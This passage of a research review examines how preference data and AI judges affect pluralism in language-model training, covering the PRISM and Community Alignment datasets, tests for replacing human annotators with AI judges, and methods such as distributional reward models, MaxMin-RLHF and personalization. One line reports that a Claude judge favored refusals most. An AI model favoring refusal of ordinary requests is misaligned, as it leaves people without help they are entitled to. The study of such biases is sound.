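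Reporting improved between 2018 and 2021. The field's main professional association introduced a checklist for authors in 2022, but reporting improved more slowly after that. Researchers also reported less when annotators evaluated a model's output than when they created a dataset. The true reporting rates may be even lower, because the search favored papers that featured human annotation prominently.

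### What a broader pool shows

Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to study a more varied pool. Their participants were born in 75 countries and included samples from the United Kingdom and the United States matched to each country's census by age, ethnicity and gender. Each participant had up to six conversations, two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial in their community. In the first turn of each conversation, they saw answers from up to four of 21 models and rated each on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They received no guidelines on what a good answer was.

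Participants' preferences depended on where they lived and what they talked about. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and PaLM 2 fell four places in the United States. These are the largest changes, and typical regional differences were smaller. Some of the variation is also noise, since rankings differed considerably even between random samples of 100 people, more than twice the size of OpenAI's pool for InstructGPT.

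The researchers then tested how much it matters who chooses the model. They let random groups from the US sample pick the model they rated highest, and measured how well it suited everybody else:

- Small groups were more likely than large ones to pick a model that suited the population badly.
- A group of 100 men tended to pick models that suited women and non-binary people less well than a representative group's choice.
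- A group of 100 White people picked models that suited the population slightly better on average than a representative group did, but these models suited non-White people less well.

The last result shows why an average can mislead. A developer who looked only at overall satisfaction would prefer the all-White group and miss that the minority was worse off.

No model suited everyone. In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of receiving a person's highest rating when it appeared with three others. That is well above the 25% expected if all models were equally popular, but most people still preferred another model. Ghafouri and colleagues found that some people in PRISM gave very different scores to identical exchanges, so some of this disagreement reflects inconsistent ratings rather than lasting differences between people.

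Demographics are also an imperfect substitute for preferences. When Kirk and colleagues tested whether age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region predicted what people wanted to discuss, only 11% of the relationships were statistically significant. So a pool that matches the census can still miss important differences of opinion. PRISM's participants were disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all spoke English.

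Recruiting a broad pool of annotators can change which answer wins, but a policy trained with one ordinary reward model will still give the winning answer too often. PRISM records who gave each rating, so researchers can use it to train models in other ways.

### Do trained models give a narrower range of answers?

Early tests suggested that further training narrows models' answers. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues in which models often gave the most common opinion a probability above 99%. Sorensen and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys to pretrained models and to versions that had received further training, then measured how far the models' answers were from those of people in each country. A distance of zero means that a model chose every option as often as people did.

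| Model | Distance from US answers, before → after | Distance from Japanese answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.47 → 0.57 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.40 → 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.33 → 0.51 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.42 → 0.43 |

For comparison, American and Japanese answers were 0.26 apart. Even before further training, every model was further than that from both countries. A base model may look fairly representative only because it is unsure and spreads its answers widely, so a smaller distance doesn't prove that it has learned what people think.

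On a personality questionnaire, most models again moved away from human answers, but GPT-3 moved closer, with its distance falling from 0.60 to 0.44. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about the GPT-3 results because they could not confirm that the "before" and "after" versions were the same model at two stages.

Training may also change whose views a model reflects. *Decoding Alignment* reports the Santurkar study's finding that pretrained models were closest to people with low incomes and moderate views, while models with further training were closest to liberal, wealthy and well-educated Americans. The annotators' backgrounds probably don't fully explain this change, at least at OpenAI, since more than half of the InstructGPT contractors were in Southeast Asia. The company's instructions to contractors and its screening of them for agreement with its researchers may have contributed.

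These results come from models that are now several generations old. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) makes the same claim, that chatbots compress cultural and moral diversity, but it reviews earlier work and contains no new test. The early comparisons also can't show how much of the narrowing came from human preferences, because some of the models had also learned to imitate written answers, which can make answers more uniform on its own. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train copies of the same model with and without the preference stage and compare the range of their answers.

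## Do AI-written answers and AI judges narrow the preferences that are learned?

Annotators choose among a few model-written answers. If those answers all express similar values, even a perfectly representative pool of annotators can't show what other values people would have preferred. Training may lose more variety when an AI judge chooses, because AI judges seem to agree with one another more than people do. The evidence that AI-written answers narrow what a model learns is stronger than the evidence that AI judges do.

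### The Community Alignment survey

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at Meta, compared the values people want in a chatbot's answers with the values expressed in models' answers in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as one for help getting over stage fright or one for a funny wedding toast to a groom the user once dated.

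For each request, people chose among four short answers. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had the same model write the other three to express different values, with two at opposite ends of a scale and one in between. In 70% of cases they used one of two scales from the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel, who identified them as the main ways in which values vary in a worldwide survey:

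- **Traditional or secular-rational:** religion and established beliefs, or reason and social change.
- **Survival or self-expression:** economic and physical security, or individual autonomy.

Answers at the traditional or survival end scored 0, balanced answers scored 0.5, and answers at the other end scored 1. A person's score on each scale was the average of their choices, excluding any default answers. Someone who chose three secular answers, two balanced ones and one traditional one would score (3 + 1 + 0) / 6, or about 0.67.

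In all five countries, people's scores centered on the balanced answer but spread widely in every direction. The countries differed little on these scales, and most of the variation was between people in the same country.

The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests in their own words, and an AI judge built on GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one. In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people fell within the models' range, counting everyone who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each scale. This count is generous because it includes people who are much more secular than any of the models. The other 59% leaned further towards tradition or security than any model did. The models' lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional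 and survival values.

The survey probably exaggerates how much people differ. Each person saw about 14 requests that used these two scales, or about seven per scale if the requests were evenly divided. Even if everyone had the same taste and picked at random among the three written answers, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.15, because seven choices are so few. But this noise can't explain why the models lean to one side of the human average.

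The comparison is also a little uneven because people chose among answers written to express particular values, while the models wrote freely. An answer that never mentions religion may count as more secular than a balanced answer that mentions it. The direction of the models' lean is therefore more certain than the 41% figure.

The judge was right 80–91% of the time on answers the researchers had labeled themselves, depending on the language and the scale. Those answers were meant to be distinct, so ordinary ones are probably harder to judge. On 120 pairs of answers from PRISM, the judge was right 85.8% of the time for the first scale and 78.3% for the second.

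Other evidence that models give similar answers is disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that models give strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, rechecked its main example, the claim that answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into two clusters, and found that they did not. They also object that the original study compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Any two answers to one prompt will look alike by that standard, and nobody had collected human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues don't settle whether models' answers are unusually similar. Meta's survey does have a human comparison, although its participants chose answers rather than writing them.

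### Nobody can choose an answer that was never offered

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If both candidate responses are secular, a religious annotator still has to pick one, and may pick the warmer one. The reward model then learns about the annotator's preference for warmth but not about any preference for religious answers.

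Developers usually generate candidate responses independently, by asking a model the same thing several times. If each answer has a probability p of expressing traditional values, the probability that a set of four contains at least one such answer is

1 − (1 − p)⁴

For the models in the study, this averaged 15% for traditional values and 30% for survival values. If p were the same for every request, it would be about 4% for traditional values, and two answers would differ in this respect only about 8% of the time (2 × 0.04 × 0.96). About 92,000 of every 100,000 comparisons would then contain no information about whether annotators prefer traditional answers, and recruiting more varied annotators would not change that number.

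Making the model more random doesn't reliably widen the range of values in its answers either. The researchers found no steady relationship between that range and temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. A model can word its advice in many ways without changing the values behind it.

To see whether this affects training, the researchers took the opening prompts from PRISM and had an AI judge play an annotator who always prefers one kind of value, such as traditional. They tried three sets of candidates:

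- independent answers from Llama 3.3 70B;
- PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models;
- answers that Llama 3.3 70B wrote together, with an instruction to make their values diverse.

They trained two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on the judge's choices, using methods that included imitating the chosen answers and Direct Preference Optimization. The judge then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original. Models trained on independent candidates won only about half the time, so training had hardly changed them, while those trained on diverse candidates won about 70–90% of the time. Diverse answers from one model also worked much better than independent answers from 21 models.

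The same judge supplied the labels and graded the results, so these win rates measure how well a model learned the judge's version of traditional values, including its mistakes. They are enough to compare the three sets of candidates, because the judge was the same for all of them, but they don't show that traditionally minded people would like the resulting answers. Each model also learned from a simulated annotator with a single, consistent preference. If a developer instead fits one ordinary reward model to everybody's choices, better candidates will let the minority express its view, but the policy may still not reflect it.

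### Asking for four different answers at once

The diverse candidates were generated with the prompt "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, meaning that one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely in the same set. The model writes all four answers together, so it can make each one different from those before it. The table shows how often a set of four contained at least one answer with each kind of value, averaged over the models.

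| Value | Four independent answers | Four answers written together |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Survival | 30% | 53% |

The instruction did not mention these values, so the models could apparently express them but rarely did so by default. If 4% of answers are traditional, a developer would need about 23 independent answers for a 60% chance of including one, which is more than any annotator could sensibly compare.

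The remedy is only partial, since two in five sets still had no traditional answer. All of these figures also rely on the AI judge. What counts as "diverse" also depends on the model, which could write a caricature of a religious person's advice or miss a difference that the two scales don't measure.

People can point out such gaps if given the chance. In an earlier, exploratory stage, the researchers invited about 200 people in each country to describe a better answer when none of the choices suited them. These people also wrote their own answers to four requests. Collecting such responses for every prompt in a large dataset would take too long, but a developer could do it for a sample.

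Developers also have a reason to keep some ordinary answers among the candidates, because the reward model will mostly score answers like these during training.

Meta's team used such a mixture to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. In the opening turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three answers written together and one default Llama answer. They explained 44% of their choices across the dataset and earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

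The most useful part for studying disagreement is probably a set of 2,582 prompts, each judged by at least ten people. With one annotator per prompt, as in PRISM, researchers can't tell whether a choice was typical. The median annotator also took part in 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, which makes it easier to separate a person's lasting preferences from passing ones. But only 2,215 of the annotators belong to the subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

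### Do AI judges agree more than people do?

Even when the candidate responses are varied enough, an AI judge could narrow what the policy learns by always favoring the same kinds of answer. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared how often AI judges and people agree. Six language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, and three people judged pairs of Chinese answers to 300 prompts.

| Who is compared | Range of agreement | Average |
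|---|---|---|
| Two people | 77–80% | 78% |
| Two AI judges | 90–96% | 93% |
| One person and one AI judge | 74–90% | 83% |

The comparison favors the AI judges in some ways, because they scored every answer on the same four criteria and saw each pair in both orders, while the people only chose a winner or declared a tie. The people were three PhD students with research interests in computer science, so a broader group might have agreed even less.

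AI judges can agree more often than people without losing any preferences worth keeping. Suppose every pair has one correct choice, and people get it wrong 12% of the time and AI judges 4%, making errors independently. Two people would then agree 0.88² + 0.12², or about 79%, of the time. Two judges would agree 92% of the time, and a person and a judge 85%. These figures are close to the ones in the table, so the judges could just be more careful than the students. But the numbers would also be similar if the judges shared a taste that only some people have. This is plausible because AI judges often share factual errors.

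A larger study gives better evidence that AI judges share preferences. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge 27,734 pairs of answers from Community Alignment, PRISM and a public chatbot comparison site. The study excluded prompts with an objectively correct answer. The judges agreed with one another about 82% of the time and with the human labels about 70% of the time. The study doesn't report how often people agreed with each other, so it can't show that the judges were more uniform than people.

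It does show that some of the judges' differences from people are consistent in direction. The researchers used a program called a sparse autoencoder to find recurring differences between paired answers, then estimated how each one affected an answer's chance of winning. All three judges favored answers about concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that embraced flexibility and uncertainty, while people leaned the other way. People were also at least seven percentage points more likely than the judges to choose answers about personal growth and resilience over answers about emotions and empathy. Greater care alone would not explain why all the judges lean the same way on matters of taste. A policy trained on their choices would probably pick up these leanings.

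AI judges also seem less reliable where people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind*, the correlation between GPT-4o's overall ratings and people's fell from 0.43 to 0.28 as the test narrowed to the answers people disagreed about most. Some decline is inevitable, since people have no consensus on these answers for a judge to match.

### How a judge can pass while a minority disappears

Developers usually check an AI judge against the majority label, and a judge can do very well on this test by ignoring a minority. Suppose 80% of annotators belong to one group and 20% to another. The groups make the same choice on 70 of 100 comparisons and opposite choices on the other 30, and nobody makes mistakes. A judge that always picks the larger group's choice matches the majority label on all 100 comparisons, even though it contradicts the smaller group on 30 of them.

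The judge agrees with a randomly chosen annotator on 70% + 30% × 0.8, or 94%, of comparisons. Two randomly chosen annotators agree on only 70% + 30% × (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 90%. By this measure the judge is a better annotator than the people it replaces. But it agrees with members of the smaller group on only 70% of comparisons, because it picks the larger group's answer every time the groups differ.

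About a fifth of the human labels on those 30 comparisons would record the smaller group's view, but none of the judge's labels would. This matters most for methods that try to preserve disagreement, because they need labels that contain it.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, developed a statistical test for deciding whether an AI judge may replace a human annotator. It needs a sample of items that at least three people have labeled:

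1. Draw a random sample of the items, and three human labels for each one.
2. Replace one of each three labels with the AI judge's.
3. Compare the agreement among the three human labels with the agreement in the mixed set.
4. Repeat this several hundred times to see how much the result varies by chance.

The test measures agreement with a score called Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A judge passes if the researchers can be about 95% confident that

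mixed agreement > human agreement − 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

If people's agreement is 0.30, for example, the mixed agreement may fall as low as 0.23. The allowed drop is larger for tasks on which people disagree more. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can pass when people hardly agree.

The study tested 18 AI judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, the judges passed in 71 of 201 cases, or 35%. This rose to 95 cases, or 47%, when each judge used the prompting method that suited it best. The result depended mostly on the task, so a judge that passes on one kind of data may well fail on another.

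In 49 of the 71 passes, replacing a person with the judge increased agreement. That is good if the person's vote was a mistake but bad if it was a minority opinion, and the standard test can't distinguish the two. Omar and colleagues showed this with simulated annotators from a larger and a smaller group. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the groups were very unequal, even if it made fewer errors than the annotators.

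They therefore suggest running the test separately within each group, and they tried this on DICES-350, a dataset in which 123 people rated the safety of the same 350 conversations. Four judges passed on the whole pool of annotators, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in all 13 age, education, gender and race groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx annotators, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others.

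All of these failures were narrow, and a judge given 13 tests could fail one by chance, so they are weak evidence that the judges neglect Latinx annotators in particular. But they show that passing for a whole pool of annotators doesn't guarantee passing for every group in it.

Another version of the test also fails judges that raise agreement too much. It doesn't require annotators' group labels, but it needs many more items. In simulations with 300 items, a judge with the same error rate as the human annotators passed only 52% of the time.

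### Can one model speak for many groups?

A developer could try to restore the missing views by asking a model to judge as different kinds of people would. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson warn in a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that models used in place of human participants can misportray identity groups and "flatten" them. Zhang and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that models answer too uniformly when they simulate the views of demographic groups.

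Suppose 55 of 100 retired teachers prefer a long answer and 45 prefer a short one. If a model plays a retired teacher 100 times and picks the long answer every time, it matches the majority but misses the preference of the other 45. A simulated panel that also includes students and farmers might look diverse even if the model gives each group only one opinion.

In Meta's survey, people in the same country differed from each other much more than the countries did, which suggests that this could be a serious problem for everyday chatbot requests. Asking an AI judge to answer first as a Brazilian and then as an Italian would miss most of that variation, even if it captured each country's average. Testing a judge within each group doesn't solve this either, because a judge that always follows the majority of retired teachers could pass the test for retired teachers.

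### Judges differ, and human feedback narrows answers too

AI judges differ in their preferences. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared four openly available judges with researchers who had chosen between answers to scientific questions. It used 12,249 comparisons to estimate how much each feature of an answer changed its chance of winning. Having one standard deviation more citations than the other answer lowered that chance by 3.5 percentage points with the human researchers and 12.8 points with a judge called Skywork, but had no significant effect with the Gemma and Qwen judges. Gemma and Qwen strongly favored longer answers, while length had little effect on Skywork's choices.

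On other features, all four judges had preferences in the same direction. Drawing on more varied sources raised an answer's chance of being preferred by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points with the judges, but by only 1.8 points with people. This may be partly because people could open the sources and the judges couldn't.

Wedgwood and colleagues also found differences between judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored refusals the most, and it was the only judge that marked answers down for expressing a personal stance without a disclaimer about being an AI. Switching judges may therefore change what the policy learns.

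A varied panel of AI judges doesn't necessarily reflect the variety among people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the answer shown second 61% of the time, while the other two judges did so 52–53% of the time. This difference makes the judges disagree more often, but it doesn't reflect what any group of users wants. To show that a panel preserves pluralism, researchers would need evidence that its disagreements match those among people.

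Human feedback can also make answers more uniform. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that researchers largely attribute the lack of variety in models' writing to the training that follows pretraining, including RLHF. This is consistent with the fact that RLHF tends to exaggerate the majority preference's lead over others, whoever supplies the labels. Training models to imitate written answers may also contribute.

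An AI judge can also make a model's answers more varied. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos had a model write several stories for the same prompt and used a judge to label each story's genre, style and tone. The model earned more reward when its stories were spread evenly across these categories and used different names, but only if they met a minimum standard of quality. Together with extra training on books, this raised measures of diversity by more than 9% on average compared with other methods. The judge agreed with human labels about 90% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with each other. These results concern variety in storytelling, which is different from a range of moral views.

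### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares the effects of human and AI feedback on pluralism with everything else held equal. Jin and colleagues and Wedgwood and colleagues compared labels, but did not train one policy on human choices and another on AI choices to see which kept more variety. Meta's training experiment used an AI judge throughout and changed only the candidates. Lee and colleagues came closer by comparing RLAIF with RLHF, but they measured only average results, which can hide harm to a minority.

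Community Alignment contains much of what a proper test would need. Researchers could have an AI judge relabel its comparisons, then train two otherwise identical policies, one on the human labels and one on the judge's. People from each group could then compare the two policies' answers, and the researchers could measure how much the answers vary. They would need to repeat this with several AI judges, because a result for one might not hold for another.

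## Which methods keep disagreement in the learned preferences, and how well do they work?

An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score for everyone, so it loses most of a minority's view whether people or AI judges supply the labels. Researchers have tried four alternatives: predicting a range of scores for each answer, training a separate reward model for each group of people, adjusting the scores to the individual user, and showing an AI judge examples of one person's past choices. All four have had some success in tests, but most of these used simulated annotators or measured something other than pluralism. Drawing finer distinctions between people also requires more human labels, and developers adopted AI judges partly to reduce the number they need.

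*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal reply and another who prefers a casual one. To compare the methods on such a case, suppose 60% of people prefer a formal answer, A, 40% prefer a casual one, B, and everyone picks their favorite nine times in ten. A then wins 58% of comparisons. As calculated earlier, if β is 0.1, an ordinary policy that starts out giving both answers equally often ends up giving A 96% of the time.

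### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues call their method distributional preference learning. For each answer, the reward model predicts an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the scores vary. The chance that A beats B is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Training adjusts the averages and spreads until the annotators' actual choices become as probable as possible. Another version of the method divides the probability among a fixed list of scores, so it can represent two camps, one that rates A highly and one that rates it poorly. Both versions learn from ordinary comparisons with no record of who made them, so a developer can use the labels it already has.

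In our case A wins 58% of the time, so the fraction inside Φ must be about 0.2. The averages could be 0.2 apart with a combined spread of 1, or 2 apart with a combined spread of 10. Comparisons with other answers narrow the possibilities but can't determine the overall scale. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every average and every standard deviation by the same number never changes a prediction. This scaling does change the policy, because multiplying all the rewards by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10.

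What the policy says also depends on how the developer turns a range of scores into a reward. Suppose opinions of A vary more, because some people find formal answers cold while hardly anyone minds a casual one. If σ is 2 for A and 1 for B, the averages must be about 0.45 apart. A developer who rewards the average gets a policy that gives A about 99% of the time. A cautious developer might instead reward a score near the bottom of each range, which the answer would exceed 99% of the time:

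- A: 0.45 − 2.33 × 2 = −4.2
- B: 0 − 2.33 × 1 = −2.3

The policy now gives B almost every time. Neither rule produces anything close to a 60–40 split. The formula also treats the two scores as independent, so the model doesn't learn that the people who like A are the ones who dislike B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried the cautious rule on the jailbreak test described earlier. An ordinary reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. The version with a fixed list of scores preferred it 32.1% of the time when it used averages, but 13.4% of the time with the cautious rule. With that rule, its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

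The method can also reveal disagreement that nobody recorded. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers:

r² = variance of the averages / (variance of the averages + average of the variances)

With averages and standard deviations, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The unknown scale cancels out, so it doesn't affect r². The drop shows that something besides the answers was affecting the choices, although the model had no information about the annotators' instructions. The method is probably most useful as a warning to look more closely at certain data. However, the hidden difference in this test was between two sets of instructions, not two groups of people.

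### Fixing the scale with rough quality labels

Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding two yes-or-no labels per answer, called anchors. One records whether the answer clears a low quality threshold, and the other whether it clears a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If an answer has an 84% chance of clearing the low one and a 50% chance of clearing the high one, its average quality must be 1, with a standard deviation of 1. If the chances were 69% and 50%, the average would still be 1, but the standard deviation would be 2.

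The comparisons used the share of annotators who preferred each answer instead of the majority verdict. This requires several labels per pair, so about 8,000 pairs from MultiPref, with four annotators each, took about 32,000 human labels. The anchors needed no human annotators because they came from an existing reward model, Skywork, or from DeepSeek-V4 acting as a judge.

For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. An ordinary reward model scored 71.7%, or 75.9% when trained on majority verdicts. On another test, PPE-P, the ordinary model scored slightly higher than the version with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash (59.3% against 58.2%).

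Part of the improvement may come from learning from a stronger judge rather than from handling disagreement, since only the anchored models had help from Skywork or DeepSeek. Each anchor also records a single AI verdict, so it contains no information about how people differ. When Fang and colleagues trained policies, they scored the answers with another reward model, which applies one standard to everybody. Their results are good evidence that anchors help in choosing widely approved answers, but not that minorities are better served.

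*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes training a set of reward models that split on each pair of responses in the same proportions as the annotators. The method doesn't need annotator identities or preset groups. In our case, 58% of the reward models would score A higher. Each reward model is used to train its own policy, so picking a policy at random for each conversation would produce A about 58% of the time. The number of reward models needed grows at most in proportion to 1/error, so halving the average error could take twice as many.

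### One reward model for each group

In *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), the developer decides how many groups to look for, and an algorithm sorts the annotators into them:

1. Start with one reward model per group.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that makes that person's choices most probable.
3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it.
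4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

The policy then maximizes

the lowest group's expected reward − β × divergence from the starting model

In our case, the majority's reward model learns that A is better, and the minority's learns that B is. Since people pick their favorite nine times in ten, each model scores its group's favorite log(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2 points, above the other answer. If the less popular answer in each group scores 0 and the policy gives A with probability p, the majority's expected reward is 2.2p and the minority's is 2.2(1 − p). The lower of the two is highest at p = 0.5, so the policy gives each answer half the time.

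In this example, the minority's protection comes from the rule for combining the groups. If the developer weighted the two rewards by group size, A would lead by 0.6 × 2.2 − 0.4 × 2.2 = 0.44, and the policy would give A about 99% of the time, slightly more often than with one ordinary reward model. Xu, Santosh and Plank suggest measuring "minority regret", the reward a minority loses compared with having a policy of its own. Here it is about 2.1 points with ordinary RLHF and 1.1 with MaxMin.

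MaxMin ignores group size. A minority of 1% would also get B half the time if its preference were equally strong, against the preference of the other 99%. The result also depends on each group's zero point, which comparisons don't determine, so a developer could add 5 points to every score from the majority's reward model. The minority would then always be worst off, and the policy would give B nearly every time. A developer therefore has to decide when groups are equally well off, because the labels don't determine this.

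Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a single reward model must leave a group worse off than a policy of its own would, by at least an amount proportional to

distinctiveness × (1 − group's share)

Distinctiveness measures how far the group's preferences are from those of the others. A simulation with GPT-4 as the annotators then showed the effect. The table gives the accuracy of one ordinary reward model as the mix of annotators changed.

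| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 2 to 1, the reward model was already no better than chance for the minority. The sorting algorithm put every simulated annotator in the right group after four rounds. For each of three pairs of groups, GPT-4 then compared the trained policies' answers with the starting model's. MaxMin's answers won 56–60% of the time for the minority, compared with 45–46% for ordinary RLHF at 10 to 1, and MaxMin did no worse for the majority.

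This comparison probably overstates MaxMin's advantage, because its rewards appear to come from an even mix of annotators. Ordinary RLHF with an even mix had win rates of 52–54% for the same groups, so a fair comparison puts the advantage at 2 to 8 points, on only 50 prompts. Real people are also harder to sort into groups than characters that GPT-4 plays from a written description. In another experiment, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and the MaxMin policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short. That case is easier than ours, in which no single answer pleases everyone.

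Sorting annotators requires knowing which labels came from the same person, and many datasets don't include this. Xu, Santosh and Plank point out that HelpSteer2 originally gave only average scores and added the individual ones later. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) raises the same difficulty for a policy that maximizes the average reward across groups. This is the best single policy under some conditions, but it may also require missing information about who the annotators were.

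### Adjusting the scores to one person

A personalized reward model takes information about the user as an input, such as some of that user's past choices. Training a whole reward model for every user would take far too many labels, so most methods share what they learn between people. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a small set of shared scoring functions and gives each person a weight for each one:

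person's score = w₁ × v₁ + w₂ × v₂ + …

Here v₁ and v₂ are the shared functions' scores for an answer, and w₁ and w₂ are the person's weights, which are non-negative and add up to 1. With five shared functions, the model has to estimate only four weights for a new person, since the fifth follows from the rest.

In our example, suppose one shared function scores A 2.2 points above B, and another scores B 2.2 points above A. People in the majority have weights of 1 and 0 on these functions, and people in the minority have 0 and 1. Someone with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would score A 0.88 points higher and choose it about 71% of the time. If the policy knows each user's weights, it almost always gives each group the answer it prefers, A for the majority and B for the minority, so about 60% of answers across all conversations are A.

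However, the policy has to guess the weights. The ordinary policy gives users their favorite 59% of the time (0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.04). A personalized policy that identified each user's favorite 70% of the time would do better. But if 90% of people preferred A, the ordinary policy would satisfy about 90% of them, and the personalized one would still satisfy only 70%. The minority would gain a lot, but fewer users overall would get their favorite. Moderately accurate personalization therefore helps most where opinion is closely divided.

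A few labels from each new user can be enough. *P-GenRM* (2026) tests a generative reward model that reads a user's earlier choices before it compares two answers. On data from Chatbot Arena, its accuracy was 59.8% with one earlier choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. The paper's explanation is that three choices are the fewest that can show a consistent pattern. Accuracy rose to 74.3% in a later variation, and on PRISM it reached 67.5%.

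These figures may be closer to the maximum possible than they look. If people make errors in 20% of their choices, as the small study of repeated choices described earlier suggested, even a perfect model of everyone's preferences would predict only 80% of those choices. The comparison is rough because that study used different questions and answers.

Other methods need much more data from each person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) tests its method on summaries of Reddit posts, with 100 or 150 comparisons from each person in the training data and 50 from each new person. At 3 minutes per comparison, 50 would take two and a half hours, which few ordinary users would tolerate. A developer could instead learn from users' existing activity. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a language model reads a user's history and writes a short description of their tastes and interests, which a reward model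 then takes as input.

### Showing an AI judge one person's choices

A developer can also skip the training and put examples of someone's choices in an AI judge's prompt. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 trained annotators, who made 4,200 judgments about the helpfulness or harmlessness of answers. Each annotator could prefer either answer or stay neutral. The judge first predicts whether the person has a preference and, if so, which answer they prefer. Before each prediction, it reads one to eight of that person's earlier judgments.

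Some examples also included a record of the annotator's clicks and reading times, or a spoken explanation of the choice, which the annotator recorded afterwards while watching a replay. The explanations helped, but the records of clicks and reading times mostly hurt. Collecting explanations took about five times as long per judgment.

| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
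| No examples | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Eight examples with explanations | 58.1% | 55.8% |

This was the best setup overall. The average gain across all 64 combinations of judge, example type and number of examples was only 2.8 points for harmlessness and 1.4 for helpfulness. Examples from the right person worked better than examples from someone else, by 2.8 and 4.4 points, so the judge learned something about the individual.

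However, He and colleagues found that the judge did not significantly outperform always guessing the person's most common verdict, a method that ignores the answers. On the judgments where an annotator disagreed with the majority, the judge was right 36–37% of the time, compared with 33% for picking one of the three verdicts at random. Accuracy was also lower for annotators who disagreed with the others more often. This is a serious weakness for preserving pluralism, because those are the annotators an ordinary judge already misses.

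All four judges in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better. He and colleagues also didn't ask annotators to repeat any judgments, so nobody knows how high the accuracy could have been.

The method requires more labels per person than the four examples after which accuracy leveled off. He and colleagues drew those examples from a pool of 40 judgments per person so that they could balance the verdicts. A developer would need further judgments to test whether the imitation works, and He and colleagues used 60 per person for that.

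### Finer groups need more labels

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed little better than chance. If this holds for each group's own reward model, two groups of equal size need at least 4,000 comparisons in total. A group that makes up 5% of the annotator pool contributes 2,000 comparisons only when the whole pool has made 40,000. Dividing people by five age bands, two genders and four religions gives 40 groups, which need at least 80,000 comparisons even if all the groups are the same size.

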